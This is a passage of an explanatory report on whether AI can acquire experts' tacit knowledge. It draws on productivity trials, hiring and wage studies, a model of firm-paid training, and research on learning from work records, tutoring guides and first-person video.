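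METR considers these numbers unreliable and thinks the real benefit was probably larger. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

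In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. Such estimates are weak evidence, because the developers in the first trial misjudged even the direction of the effect. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

If AI did come to save these developers time, it was probably because the newer tools made fewer mistakes and worked out more of a project's customs from its code, rather than because the developers had written down what they knew. Tacit knowledge could still have limited the savings, but it would not explain why the earlier tools slowed people down.

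### Office work with the files supplied

Most of the information a programmer needs for a task is in the project's files, but in other jobs somebody has to gather it. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and purchasing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied the files needed for each task. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

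The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the human expert in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83 per cent for GPT-5.4. Little of this work was public in the form the models saw, so the lack of a published answer did not seriously hinder a model that had the files and clear instructions.

Patwardhan and colleagues also ran a test similar to the comparison with and without private notes. They cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files or how to lay out the result. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter instructions. The model and the task were the same, so the missing information caused the drop. But human experts might have done worse with those instructions too, and some of the lost marks may reflect layout more than substance.

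The oven maker's purchasing manager could easily set a task in the style of GDPval by attaching three price quotes and asking for a comparison that includes freight. But her work more often starts with a remark from the factory that motors are getting expensive. She then has to decide which files matter, whom to call and whether the complaint is true. A high score on prepared tasks does not show that a model can do this part of the job.

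Anthropic found signs that businesses struggle to supply such information. Its *Economic Index* report of September 2025 looked at how companies' software used its Claude models. When the input for a task was 1 per cent longer, the output was on average only 0.38 per cent longer:

output length ∝ (input length)^0.38

Companies that supplied twice as much material received answers about 30 per cent longer. Anthropic suggested that complex tasks need a lot of context, and that firms whose information is scattered may have to reorganise it before they can use AI for such work.

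The pattern fits that explanation but is weak evidence for it. A company that asks a model to find one clause in a long contract will send a lot of text and get back a sentence, even if it had the contract ready. Length is also a crude measure of complexity. The data covers only companies that had managed to use the model, so it cannot show what stopped the others.

When firms have trouble supplying context, the cause may be restricted access or incompatible software rather than tacit knowledge. The purchasing manager's price history might be in a database that the AI software has no permission to open, or in an old program that cannot exchange data with it. An administrator might be able to fix the permissions in a morning, but a better model would not solve either problem.

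### Unpublished research and laboratory work

Research questions with no published answer test whether a model can go beyond what it has read. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two AI research papers that had not yet been published. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

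The agents could evidently write and run the necessary code without a published example. They may instead have lacked experienced researchers' judgement about which experiments would convince their colleagues, and much of that judgement is tacit. Collins and Thorne found something similar among physicists, who dismissed a paper for reasons an outsider could not have seen in it.

There are simpler explanations, however. A research project involves many decisions in a row, and an agent that makes each one correctly 95 per cent of the time will get through thirty without a mistake in only about 21 per cent of attempts (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). The authors had also answered the questions in their own way and may have been hard to please. Two cases are not enough to show that the lack of published knowledge was responsible. To test that, researchers would have to give agents equally open questions in well-documented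 fields, and ask the same judges to assess work by human outsiders.

Laboratory work also requires manual skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks over the summer of 2025.

In the group with models, 5.2 per cent completed the core series, compared with 6.6 per cent of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either.

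One would expect this result if the tasks depended on what Collins calls somatic knowledge, which people acquire by practice. But both groups could read whatever was public, so the trial measured only what a model added to an internet search. It did not test how much an experienced colleague in the lab would have added. The novices may also have run out of time, or not known what to ask. So few people completed the series that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and the models it used are now more than a year old.

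### Why mathematics is different

In mathematics, AI systems have done very well on problems with no published answer. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, which keeps most of them private. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected version. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems, so the result is not entirely independent. In October 2026, OpenAI went beyond set problems and published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model.

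One reason for this success is that an unpublished answer in mathematics can follow from published knowledge. A correct proof needs only the definitions and earlier theorems, which are in print. In the terms of Cunningham's formula, the new question lies within the span of the old ones, though finding the combination may take a great deal of work.

A model can also do well on unpublished material outside mathematics. In *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, Lee, a technology journalist, describes giving ChatGPT nine paragraphs of an essay that he wrote in 2012 and never published. It correctly named him as the author, although it could not point to anything specific that identified him. Lee has published a great deal of other writing, from which the model could have learned his style. He notes that this works only for authors who are well represented in the training data. This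 is a single anecdote, but it shows why a model may do well on one private document and still have learned none of the private facts in another.

Mathematics also has the quick, reliable checks that suit reinforcement learning. For example, a computer can check whether a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, is valid. A commenter on the Cosmos Institute blog argues that tacit knowledge in mathematics and coding "doesn't have to be written down first", because the machine can develop some of it by trial and error. In biology and materials science, by contrast, the commenter says a model mostly has to work from tidied-up records of what other people did.

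This is an argument rather than a test. Mathematics differs from laboratory work in having a large public literature, experiments that are easy to run and exact answers, so AI's success there cannot show which of these matters most. Programming has most of the same advantages, and models still scored about ten points lower on the start-ups' code. But a start-up's tests check only what somebody thought to test, whereas Lean checks every step of a proof.

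Even in mathematics, some of the work cannot be verified by such a check. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Mathematicians can use Lean to confirm that a theorem is true, but not to judge whether it is worth knowing, which they learn to do largely from one another. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had a similar problem, since they could check by computer whether their code ran but not whether the experiment would persuade anyone.

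## Do hiring and pay show that experience still holds knowledge AI lacks?

Employers' decisions about hiring and pay concern whole jobs, while tests on prepared tasks leave out much of what people do at work. If AI can replace codified knowledge but not tacit knowledge, hiring and pay for novices should fall relative to those for experienced colleagues in the occupations where AI is most useful. A graduate who applies to the oven maker's purchasing department has learned contract law and freight terms from books, and a chatbot can supply both. The purchasing manager can use the chatbot too, but she also has a sense of when a supplier is bluffing.

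If employers hired fewer beginners, that would fit this prediction but not prove it, because they also hire fewer beginners when borrowing is expensive, when staff work from home, or when they need fewer people.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this pattern in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million workers in the sample each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4-based ratings of how easily a language model could automate each occupation's tasks.

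Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups. It grew by about 10 per cent in the other three, which serve as the comparison. The gap is therefore

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

Employment of young people in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people and had not dismissed more of them.

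The paper's headline figure has risen with each version, partly because the measure changed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) first reported a relative decline of 13 per cent, then 16 per cent in their November update. Both figures came from a statistical model that allowed for shocks to particular firms. The latest figure, 19 per cent, is a simple comparison, and by that measure the gap was already 15 per cent in July 2025.

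The statistical model's estimates have become less stable. Under the original rules for selecting firms, the estimated decline in the most exposed group shrank from about 11 per cent in the first version to about 5 per cent with the latest data, and the smaller figure could easily be due to chance. The estimate for the second most exposed group held up, at about 12 per cent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace codified knowledge, which they call "the core of formal education", while making experienced people's tacit knowledge more useful. To examine this, they had a language model read 7,514 job titles with descriptions and score each from 1 to 10 for codified and for tacit knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and older people's grew faster in those with high tacit scores. After controlling for the share of graduates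 in each occupation, the result for young people disappears but the result for older people remains.

This is weak evidence, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call it "purely suggestive". The paper's main text describes the scores as an index built from required education and experience, but the appendix describes them differently. The appendix's instructions to the model also classed programming as codified knowledge and managing people as tacit. The scores may therefore largely separate managers from everyone else, and they would miss the unwritten customs that experienced programmers know.

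Brynjolfsson and colleagues find more direct evidence in records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. Some users hand over a whole task, while others use the model as an aid. In occupations where handing over whole tasks was one standard deviation more common (a typical gap between occupations), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. This effect shrank steadily with age. But people tend to hand over routine tasks, and firms tend to give those tasks to junior staff, so the same pattern could appear even if AI could do senior staff's work equally well.

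### Seniority, interest rates and remote work

Experienced workers may have kept their jobs simply because they already had them. Suppose the oven maker has 20 order clerks, four of them under 26. In an ordinary year, one of the four turns 26, another resigns and an older clerk retires, so the company hires two graduates.

Suppose a company has 20 clerks, four of them under 26, and AI takes over a tenth of every clerk's work. The company now needs only 18 clerks, so it hires nobody that year. It ends up with two clerks under 26 and still has 16 older ones. The number of young clerks has halved and the number of older ones hasn't changed, even though AI was equally good at everyone's work.

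New hires offer a better test, because the cost of dismissing existing workers doesn't protect applicants. If that cost is all that protects experienced workers, firms should cut hiring equally at every age. If experience supplies something AI lacks, firms should favour experienced applicants. The ADP records modestly support the second explanation. Between 2019 and 2025, young people's share of new hires fell by 1.1 percentage points more in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI. But nearly half of that shift had happened by 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

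Studying people who change careers at 45 would help separate the effect of tacit knowledge from that of age. If employers want tacit knowledge, these newcomers should struggle as new graduates do. If employers just prefer older staff, the newcomers should do about as well as other 45-year-olds. The ADP study sorts workers by age, so it does not make this comparison. Comparing countries with low and high firing costs would show how much those costs matter.

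Interest rates look like a weaker explanation. They began to rise in the US in March 2022, shortly before the gap opened, but the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to be less exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity reduced the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The gap also kept growing after rates started to fall. However, the sensitivity measure mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss part of the effect on office work.

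Adjusting for education makes much more difference, cutting the estimate to about 9 points. It is hard to know which figure to prefer. If AI replaces what people learn in college, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect. But the lower figure is better if the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared, or if demand for graduates fell for some other reason unrelated to AI.

In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job advertisements to dispute AI's role in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring disappeared once the study accounted for remote work. When they ran the same analysis on the ADP records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in young people's share of hires, and remote work did not. They attribute the disagreement to the data. Lambert and Schindler also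 define "junior" by role, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues define it by age.

Even if remote work is the main cause, tacit knowledge may still be involved. A manager who works from home cannot easily let a trainee listen to her calls, so a firm may decide novices are no longer worth training. That would show that tacit knowledge is hard to pass on at a distance, but not that AI lacks it.

It is also uncertain how far the ADP figures apply to the whole country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The smaller gap could have been due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources showed similar gaps, at 23 and 21 points. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, and some of the later decline reversed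 that boom. But they were roughly back to their earlier position by November 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years.

SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the US and the UK. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, also found a link between AI exposure and falling employment only among younger workers. They concluded that AI had so far only slightly affected overall unemployment. These results make the age pattern more believable but don't establish its cause.

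### What experienced workers earn

Pay could help show why experienced workers have kept their jobs. If AI makes them more productive, firms should compete for them and their wages should rise. Firms would have no such reason to raise wages if they have kept these workers only because dismissing them is costly.

*AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (Davis, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas) compares the wages of experienced workers and beginners in 205 occupations. The median experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers' wages exceed those of beginners, was 40 per cent. The premium was below 10 per cent for fast-food cooks and ticket agents, and above 100 per cent for lawyers and credit analysts.

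Across all the occupations, exposure to AI had no relationship with wage growth after 2022. But when Davis allowed the effect of exposure to vary with the experience premium, a pattern appeared. His estimates imply roughly that

effect on wage growth = −0.28 + 0.0058 × *P*

Here *P* is the experience premium in per cent, and the effect is the change in wage growth, in percentage points, for each standard deviation of exposure to AI. At the median premium, the effect is −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. It becomes positive at a premium of nearly 50 per cent and reaches 0.2 for occupations with premiums near the top of the range.

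Davis explains this by the role codified knowledge plays in each person's job. Working through the standard ratios is the most expert thing a new credit analyst does, so AI that can do it takes away her main contribution. For her supervisor, that work is routine, and AI leaves him more time to judge whether the borrower's story makes sense.

However, the experience premium is a rough measure of tacit knowledge. Senior lawyers, for example, earn more partly because clients know them and follow them from firm to firm. Average wages can also rise simply because an occupation has fewer beginners, which Davis does not discuss. Suppose an occupation has 20 beginners earning $50,000 and 80 experienced workers earning $100,000. If slower hiring cuts the number of beginners to 15, the average wage rises by 2.3 per cent without anyone getting a raise. If the experienced workers earn $55,000 instead,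 a premium of 10 per cent, the same change raises the average by just 0.4 per cent. Slower hiring in exposed occupations could therefore produce Davis's pattern by itself.

Following the same people over time avoids this problem. In the ADP records, real base pay grew more slowly for workers who stayed with one employer if their jobs were more exposed to AI, and not only for the young. If AI had made experience more valuable, one would expect the opposite. But starting pay for older recruits rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. Both differences were small, and base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations. Wages can also take years to adjust.

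So far, the pay data do not clearly show that AI has raised the value of experience. The hiring data support this more, but they would look much the same if firms had merely stopped replacing people who left.

### Who pays to train the next expert?

Hiring fewer juniors, whatever the reason, may affect how much tacit knowledge people have later. The purchasing manager learned to recognise a false promise by making calls for years, many of them about orders that a chatbot could now handle. If her employer no longer needs anyone to make those calls, it is unclear how her successor will learn to do so.

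Firms have long been reluctant to pay for training that workers could take to a rival. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* describes how law firms bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for contract review by first-year lawyers, which helps pay for their training before they can leave. A thousand hours at $500 bring in $500,000. If AI reviews the contracts, firms may lose that revenue.

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this bargain mathematically. The novice has no money to pay for training and cannot make a binding promise to pay later, so he works in exchange for it. In an earlier model without AI, which Kellogg Insight describes, the expert deliberately teaches slowly because a fully trained novice would leave.

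AI changes the bargain in two ways. It raises the floor by doing simple work that novices used to do, and it may raise the ceiling by making fully trained people more productive. Garicano and Rayo compare the two with a ratio:

*R* = value of a trained expert who uses AI / value of AI working alone

Garicano and Rayo find that training is certain to remain at least as profitable as before if *R* is greater than *e*, the mathematical constant of about 2.72. Their revised abstract compares the expert with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI, which is roughly equivalent.

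A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows where *e* comes from. A fully trained buyer produces $100,000 a year. A trainee works unpaid until his training is complete, but he can leave at any time and earn the value of what he can already produce. Both he and the firm discount future money at a continuous rate of 20 per cent a year. With *T* years of training left, he will stay only if his current output is no more than

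100,000 × *e*^(−0.2*T*)

With five years left, this limit is about $37,000. The firm therefore teaches him enough at the start to produce $37,000 a year, and teaches him the rest gradually. His output grows at the same rate as the discount, so each year of his work is worth $37,000 in today's money, and all five are worth about $184,000. No other length of training would earn the firm more, and at this length his starting output is exactly his final output divided by *e*.

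If AI does all work below a certain level for free, the firm has no use for a trainee until he can work above that level, so it has to teach him that much immediately. That leaves it with less knowledge to offer him as a reason to stay.

| | Value of AI alone | Value of trained buyer | *R* | Years of training | Trainee's work, in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | $100,000 | – | 5.0 | $184,000 |
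| Weak AI | $30,000 | $100,000 | 3.3 | 5.0 | $184,000 |
| Better AI | $60,000 | $100,000 | 1.7 | 2.6 | $153,000 |
| Strong AI | $80,000 | $100,000 | 1.25 | 1.1 | $89,000 |
| Strong AI that also helps experts | $80,000 | $200,000 | 2.5 | 4.6 | $367,000 |

If recruiting and teaching a trainee costs $120,000, the firm gains $33,000 with the better AI but loses $31,000 with the strong AI, so it stops hiring. It starts hiring again if AI also doubles what a trained buyer can produce, even though *R* is still below *e*. A ratio above *e* guarantees that training pays, but training can also pay when the ratio is lower. Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, likewise says that the risk of collapse below the threshold is greatest when taking on a trainee is expensive. The example also counts the trainee's full output as a gain to the firm. If he only took over work that AI would have done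 for free, the firm would gain less and stop hiring sooner.

Nobody appears to have measured *R* for real occupations, so we cannot tell from the model which kinds of training are in danger. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, summarises a study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum in which firms that had adopted AI hired fewer juniors but promoted more of their existing staff. This may mean that people already in these careers are still learning, but that fewer are starting them.

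*Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (Kim, 2026) describes several remedies that follow from the model. Trainees could agree to lower pay for a long period after training, or governments could offer grants and loans. Rayo prefers better education, so that graduates arrive able to do more than AI can do alone. In the example, this would reduce the $120,000 that the firm spends on each trainee. But universities mostly teach codified knowledge, and a course probably could not teach someone to hear over the telephone that a delivery will be late.

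Any shortage of experts would take many years to appear. A Brookings essay attributes much of the current productivity gain to people who developed their judgement before AI existed, and most of them will keep working for years. Graduates whom firms did not hire in 2026 will reach their late thirties around 2040, so today's figures for experienced workers cannot show whether anyone will be ready to replace them.

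## Can AI learn tacit knowledge from records of people at work?

If firms train fewer beginners, they will need another way to pass on what their experienced staff know, and their own records might provide one. Work traces such as message threads, call transcripts, code changes and screen recordings show what experts did, even when the experts could not have explained it.

### How a work trace becomes advice

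Customer support is a simple example, because the software already stores every conversation:

1. A customer writes that she can't log in. A skilled support worker asks two or three questions before proposing a remedy, though he has no rule for when to ask and when to answer.
2. The chat software keeps the whole conversation.
3. The company records how it ended, including whether the worker solved the problem and how long that took.
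4. Training software adjusts a language model on thousands of these conversations, so that it favours replies that tended to come before good outcomes.
5. Another customer writes with a login problem, and the model suggests a reply to whoever is on duty, who may have started last week.

The new worker receives a suggested sentence that he can send, edit or ignore. Nobody states the rule behind it, though he may work it out himself after seeing enough suggestions.

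The fourth step requires a fair comparison. If the best workers got the easiest customers, their conversations would end well whatever they wrote, and the model would learn to copy habits that made no difference.

### Support workers and a model from 2020

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies the effects of a tool of this kind, which a large American software company introduced in 2020 and 2021. The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses. Chats went to whoever was free, so the best workers did not get easier customers.

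The tool's developer further trained one of OpenAI's GPT models on past conversations, labelled with outcomes such as whether the worker had solved the problem. The developer also flagged conversations by workers the company considered top performers. The tool suggested replies and linked to the company's internal technical documents.

The model was from the GPT-3 generation, about two years older than ChatGPT and far weaker than current systems, so the size of the gains is a poor guide to what a company would get from a tool bought in 2026. But the model's age may make the study better evidence about what AI can learn from work traces, because a weaker model had less knowledge from public text to begin with.

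Workers got the tool at different times, mainly because only two people ran the training sessions and the budget covered a limited number of users. In the average team, 5 per cent of workers had it in October 2020 and about 70 per cent in January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare workers who had the tool with others who did not have it yet, using the equation

*y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *γX*ᵢₜ + *β*AIᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

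Here *y*ᵢₜ is the number of problems that worker *i* solved per hour in month *t*. The term *α*ᵢ allows for the worker's usual ability, *δ*ₜ for anything that affected everyone that month, such as tax season, and *γX*ᵢₜ for time in the job. AIᵢₜ is 1 if the worker had the tool and 0 if not, so *β* is the effect of the tool. The last term is the variation that the other terms don't account for.

The estimate of *β* was 0.30. Workers had previously solved 1.97 problems an hour, so the gain was 15 per cent. (In a 2023 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put it at 14 per cent, with 34 per cent for novices.) The average hides large differences:

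| Workers | Change in problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| All | +0.30 (15%) |
| Least skilled fifth | +0.5 (36%) |
| Most skilled fifth | No gain |
| Less than a month in the job | +0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | No gain |

Managers decided who got the tool first, and they might have favoured workers who were about to improve anyway. But in a randomised pilot in August 2020, the 22 workers who received the tool improved more than colleagues without it, and the difference was similar to that in the main rollout.

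Novices gained most from the tool and the best workers gained little, as we would expect if it was passing on the best workers' methods. The best workers even became slightly worse at solving problems and satisfying customers, perhaps because accepting a suggestion was easier than thinking of a better reply. New workers who had the tool from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that those without it took eight to ten months to reach.

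After they got the tool, less skilled workers also came to write more like experts, whose own wording changed less. When the software broke down and made no suggestions, workers kept some of their improvement, especially if they had been following its advice closely. They had evidently learned something they could use on their own.

The workers may not have learned anything tacit. The tool's links led to internal documents, which are codified and privately held, so workers may simply have found the right page faster. The tool also improved their English, and a model can learn English from public text. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the earlier evidence only as "consistent with" the spread of good practices. A company could test this more directly by giving half its novices a version of the tool trained without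 the top performers' conversations. If those novices improved as much as the others, the top performers' tacit knowledge would not explain the gains.

### Turning examples into written guidance

Any rules the support tool learned stayed in the model's weights. By contrast, Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o use 320 tutoring conversations to write a guide for mathematics tutors that a novice could read.

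Cho and colleagues also had GPT-4o write a guide without seeing any conversations, to find out what the conversations contributed. For another guide, GPT-4o saw the conversations but had to write exactly three steps, like the guide based on interviews with experts. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 10, how far the replies of novices who read each guide fell short of the experts' replies.

| Guidance | Gap between experts and novices |
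|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without conversations | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-4o from conversations, in three steps | 0.46 |
| From interviews with experts, in three steps | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o from conversations, in any number of steps | −0.09 |

Novices who used the last guide, which had eight steps, scored about the same as experts. The model needed the conversations to produce it, since the guide it wrote without them was no better than the experts' own account. But the three-step guide from the same conversations was also no better than that account. The experts may therefore have seemed unable to explain themselves partly because of the format in which researchers wrote up the interviews.

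The extra gain over the experts' guide was mainly in how caring the replies seemed, with no clear difference in how useful they were. The eight-step guide gave tutors the widely known advice to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60 per cent of its readers' replies opened with something like "Great job". When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, it scored about as high overall with a college's public web page of general tips on correcting students as it did with the eight-step guide. Its replies were more caring with the web page and more useful with the guide. Cho and colleagues did not give the web page to novices, so it is unclear how much of their gain the novices could have got from it.

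The method also depends on enough examples and a good enough model. With only one to three conversations, the guides varied in quality, and GPT-4o's replies were at or below the experts' level. Larger samples gave consistently better results, which eventually levelled off. Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from March 2024, did not benefit from the guides it wrote.

### Asking the staff

A company without suitable records could ask its employees what they know. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) designed an AI agent that questions employees in order to describe a table in a company's database, including what each column means and how people use it. The agent questions one employee, updates its description, grades it and looks for gaps. It then asks another question or moves on to someone else, often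 a colleague the employee has mentioned.

Zuin and colleagues tested the agent in 864 simulations of companies with 20 to 200 staff, with the language model GPT-4o mini playing every employee. In each, one employee knew everything about the table, while others knew only what had spread to them. The agent reached the fully informed employee in about 30 per cent of the simulations, so it usually had to piece the description together from several people.

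In 94.9 per cent of the simulations, the final description mentioned every column. This was easy to achieve, because the agent knew the column names before it spoke to anyone. Ratings of the content, which also came from a language model, averaged 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original and 2.7 for coherence.

Zuin and colleagues give no figures for real staff. They say that they have begun to use the agent at Kunumi, the Brazilian company they work for, and that early results suggest better documentation.

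The simulations cannot show whether an agent could draw out tacit knowledge, because each simulated employee was given its knowledge as text. Real employees may forget, guess, keep things to themselves or tire of questions. In the simulated companies with 200 staff, the agent made an average of 36 contacts to describe one table.

Questions work best for what Collins calls relational knowledge, such as what the purchasing manager knew about the pallets but never thought to mention. Questions would probably reveal little about how she recognises a false promise.

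### Concepts that models fail to pass on in words

Interviews and written guides can transmit only what people can put into words. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that limit for AI systems, using 1,270 concepts that people apply when judging texts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise.

For each concept, a sender model receives a written description and marks a set of texts "yes" or "no". A receiver model receives the texts and marks but not the description, and writes a description that would explain the marks. The sender then applies both descriptions to new texts. If the two sets of answers match, the receiver has recovered the concept.

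Spangher and colleagues score the match by mutual information, which measures how much one set of answers reveals about the other. If each description gives "yes" for half the texts and the two agree on a share *a* of them, the score in bits is

*I* = 1 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*)

Perfect agreement gives 1 bit, agreement on 90 per cent of the texts gives 0.53 bits, and agreement on half, as guessing would produce, gives 0.

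They ran the test with 14 models of different sizes and searched for the most effective wording of each description. They then examined how the score for each concept changed with the models' general capability, *z*. If it was levelling off, they fitted the curve

score = *L* / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*z* − *z*₀)))

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* the steepness and *z*₀ the midpoint. They compared the ceiling with the models' performance on simple rules, such as whether a text contains a question mark. A concept counted as bounded if even the highest plausible value of *L* was below that standard.

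By this test, models could already pass on 321 concepts, and their scores on another 884 were still rising with capability. The other 65 were bounded. GPT-5.6, a much stronger model than the original 14, also fell short on all 65. Showing the receiver 90 marked texts instead of 30 did not help, and adding examples to the sender's description made very little difference.

Spangher and colleagues connect the bounded concepts with Collins's collective tacit knowledge because many of them, such as a community's in-jokes, depend on who wrote a text and for whom. Their figures support a weaker claim, that such concepts are unusually common among the bounded ones, though most of the 65 are of other kinds. Concepts involving identity and social groups made up 23 per cent of the bounded ones, or about 15, and another 15 per cent relied on something else outside the text. The classification of individual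 concepts is also uncertain, since 163 of the 1,270 might easily have been put in a different group.

The comparison with people fits Collins's view better. Spangher and colleagues found earlier studies of human agreement on 37 of the bounded concepts, and people agreed at least moderately well on 28. For example, trained annotators largely agreed on whom a dark-humour meme was mocking. People may find this easy because they belong to the society the joke is about. However, these studies measured whether people apply a concept the same way, which is easier than working out an unnamed concept from examples.

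Similar caution applies to the models' successes. People agreed poorly on 53 per cent of the passable or improving concepts for which there was research. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that a receiver can score well by recovering a consistent rule that isn't what people mean by the concept.

The texts came from fields such as humour, creative writing and peer review, so the results may not apply to factual or procedural work. A limit on what models can communicate to each other also doesn't establish a limit on what they can learn from records of work. The support tool, for example, never had to describe what made a reply good. Ordinary post-training raised scores much less on bounded concepts than on the rest, but that is different from training a model on thousands of labelled examples of one bounded concept.

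### Learning manual skill from video

Chat logs don't record how people knead dough or fit a motor. For skills like these, robotics researchers have turned to first-person video, which people record with cameras on their heads or glasses while they work. *EgoStudy* (2026) explains that a robot's model can learn from how the person's hands move and what happens to the objects they touch.

More video has produced better results so far. *EgoScale* (2026) trained a model on over 20,000 hours and found that its error in predicting hand movements followed a rule of the form

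error = *a* − *b* log₁₀(hours)

An increase from 2,000 to 20,000 hours therefore reduced the error by as much as an increase from 200 to 2,000. Real robots also performed better when the error on the videos was lower, and the gains had not levelled off. But the model still needed a small second stage of training on matched human and robot demonstrations. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a later system, Dyna-2, that learned from a million hours of human video. The paper reports that the variety of the videos matters as well as their length.

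Human video can be better training material than recordings of robots. *HumanScale* (2026) trained the same kind of model on each and found that human video prepared robots better for unfamiliar situations, while robot recordings stopped helping sooner. A likely reason is that people handle a much wider range of objects in daily life than operators can cheaply record robots handling.

A few minutes of video may be enough to teach a robot a simple task. *HumanEgo* (2026) trained robots on minutes of video of people, with no robot data, and the robots succeeded in 92.5 per cent of attempts on average across four tasks. Their success rate was 41 percentage points higher than when the same amount of time was spent recording a remote-controlled robot for the training data.

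These robots had simple two-fingered grippers and were accurate to about a centimetre. The method assumes that an object stays fixed in the robot's grip, so it fails if the object slips or the robot has to turn it. Serôdio's sourdough bakers relied on a feel for how sticky the dough was, and an ordinary camera does not record pressure on the fingertips. A model might still infer some of what the bakers felt from how the dough stretches.

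Human and robot bodies also move differently, so developers have to convert the video first. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes one project that turned about 1,900 hours of human video into more than 18,000 hours of robot training data by transferring the people's movements to robot bodies and inserting robot arms into the footage. Lorica writes that human video is useful raw material but is not the same as robot experience.

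### What the records leave out

Much of an expert's skill lies in rejecting options, which she does without comment. The purchasing manager may look at a cheap quotation, remember a worrying remark and never call the supplier. Her files will contain the quotation but nothing about the decision. A chat log likewise contains the reply a worker sent but not the ones he decided against. The tutoring data was unusually informative because it paired a poor reply with a better one, but earlier researchers had to ask experts to write the better replies specially.

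Records of what people did can be misleading if they omit the reasons. Suppose a manager phones suppliers about 100 orders that worry her, and her calls reduce the number that arrive late from 70 to 40. Of 900 other orders, 90 arrive late. The records show that 40 per cent of the orders with a call were late, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. A model that learned only from these figures might advise a novice not to phone, because the records don't show that she called about orders she already suspected would be late.

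Outcomes may be missing too. The company never learns whether the supplier the manager turned down would have delivered on time. Even in customer support, where firms measure a great deal, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that subcontractors had not consistently recorded the quality of every worker's chats. Without that information, a model can learn which replies are quick but not whether they solved the problem.

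Rare cases are the hardest to learn from records. The support tool made no suggestion when it had too little training data. Its benefits were greatest for what Brynjolfsson and colleagues call "moderately rare" problems, which workers seldom saw but the records still covered adequately. Suppose a problem occurs once in 10,000 cases. A company with 3 million chats on file would have about 300 examples. A purchasing department that places 2,000 orders a year would average one every five years, with about a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in a given five-year period (0.9999^10,000). Some firms might be able to buy records from others, but the records would help only if the cases were similar enough.

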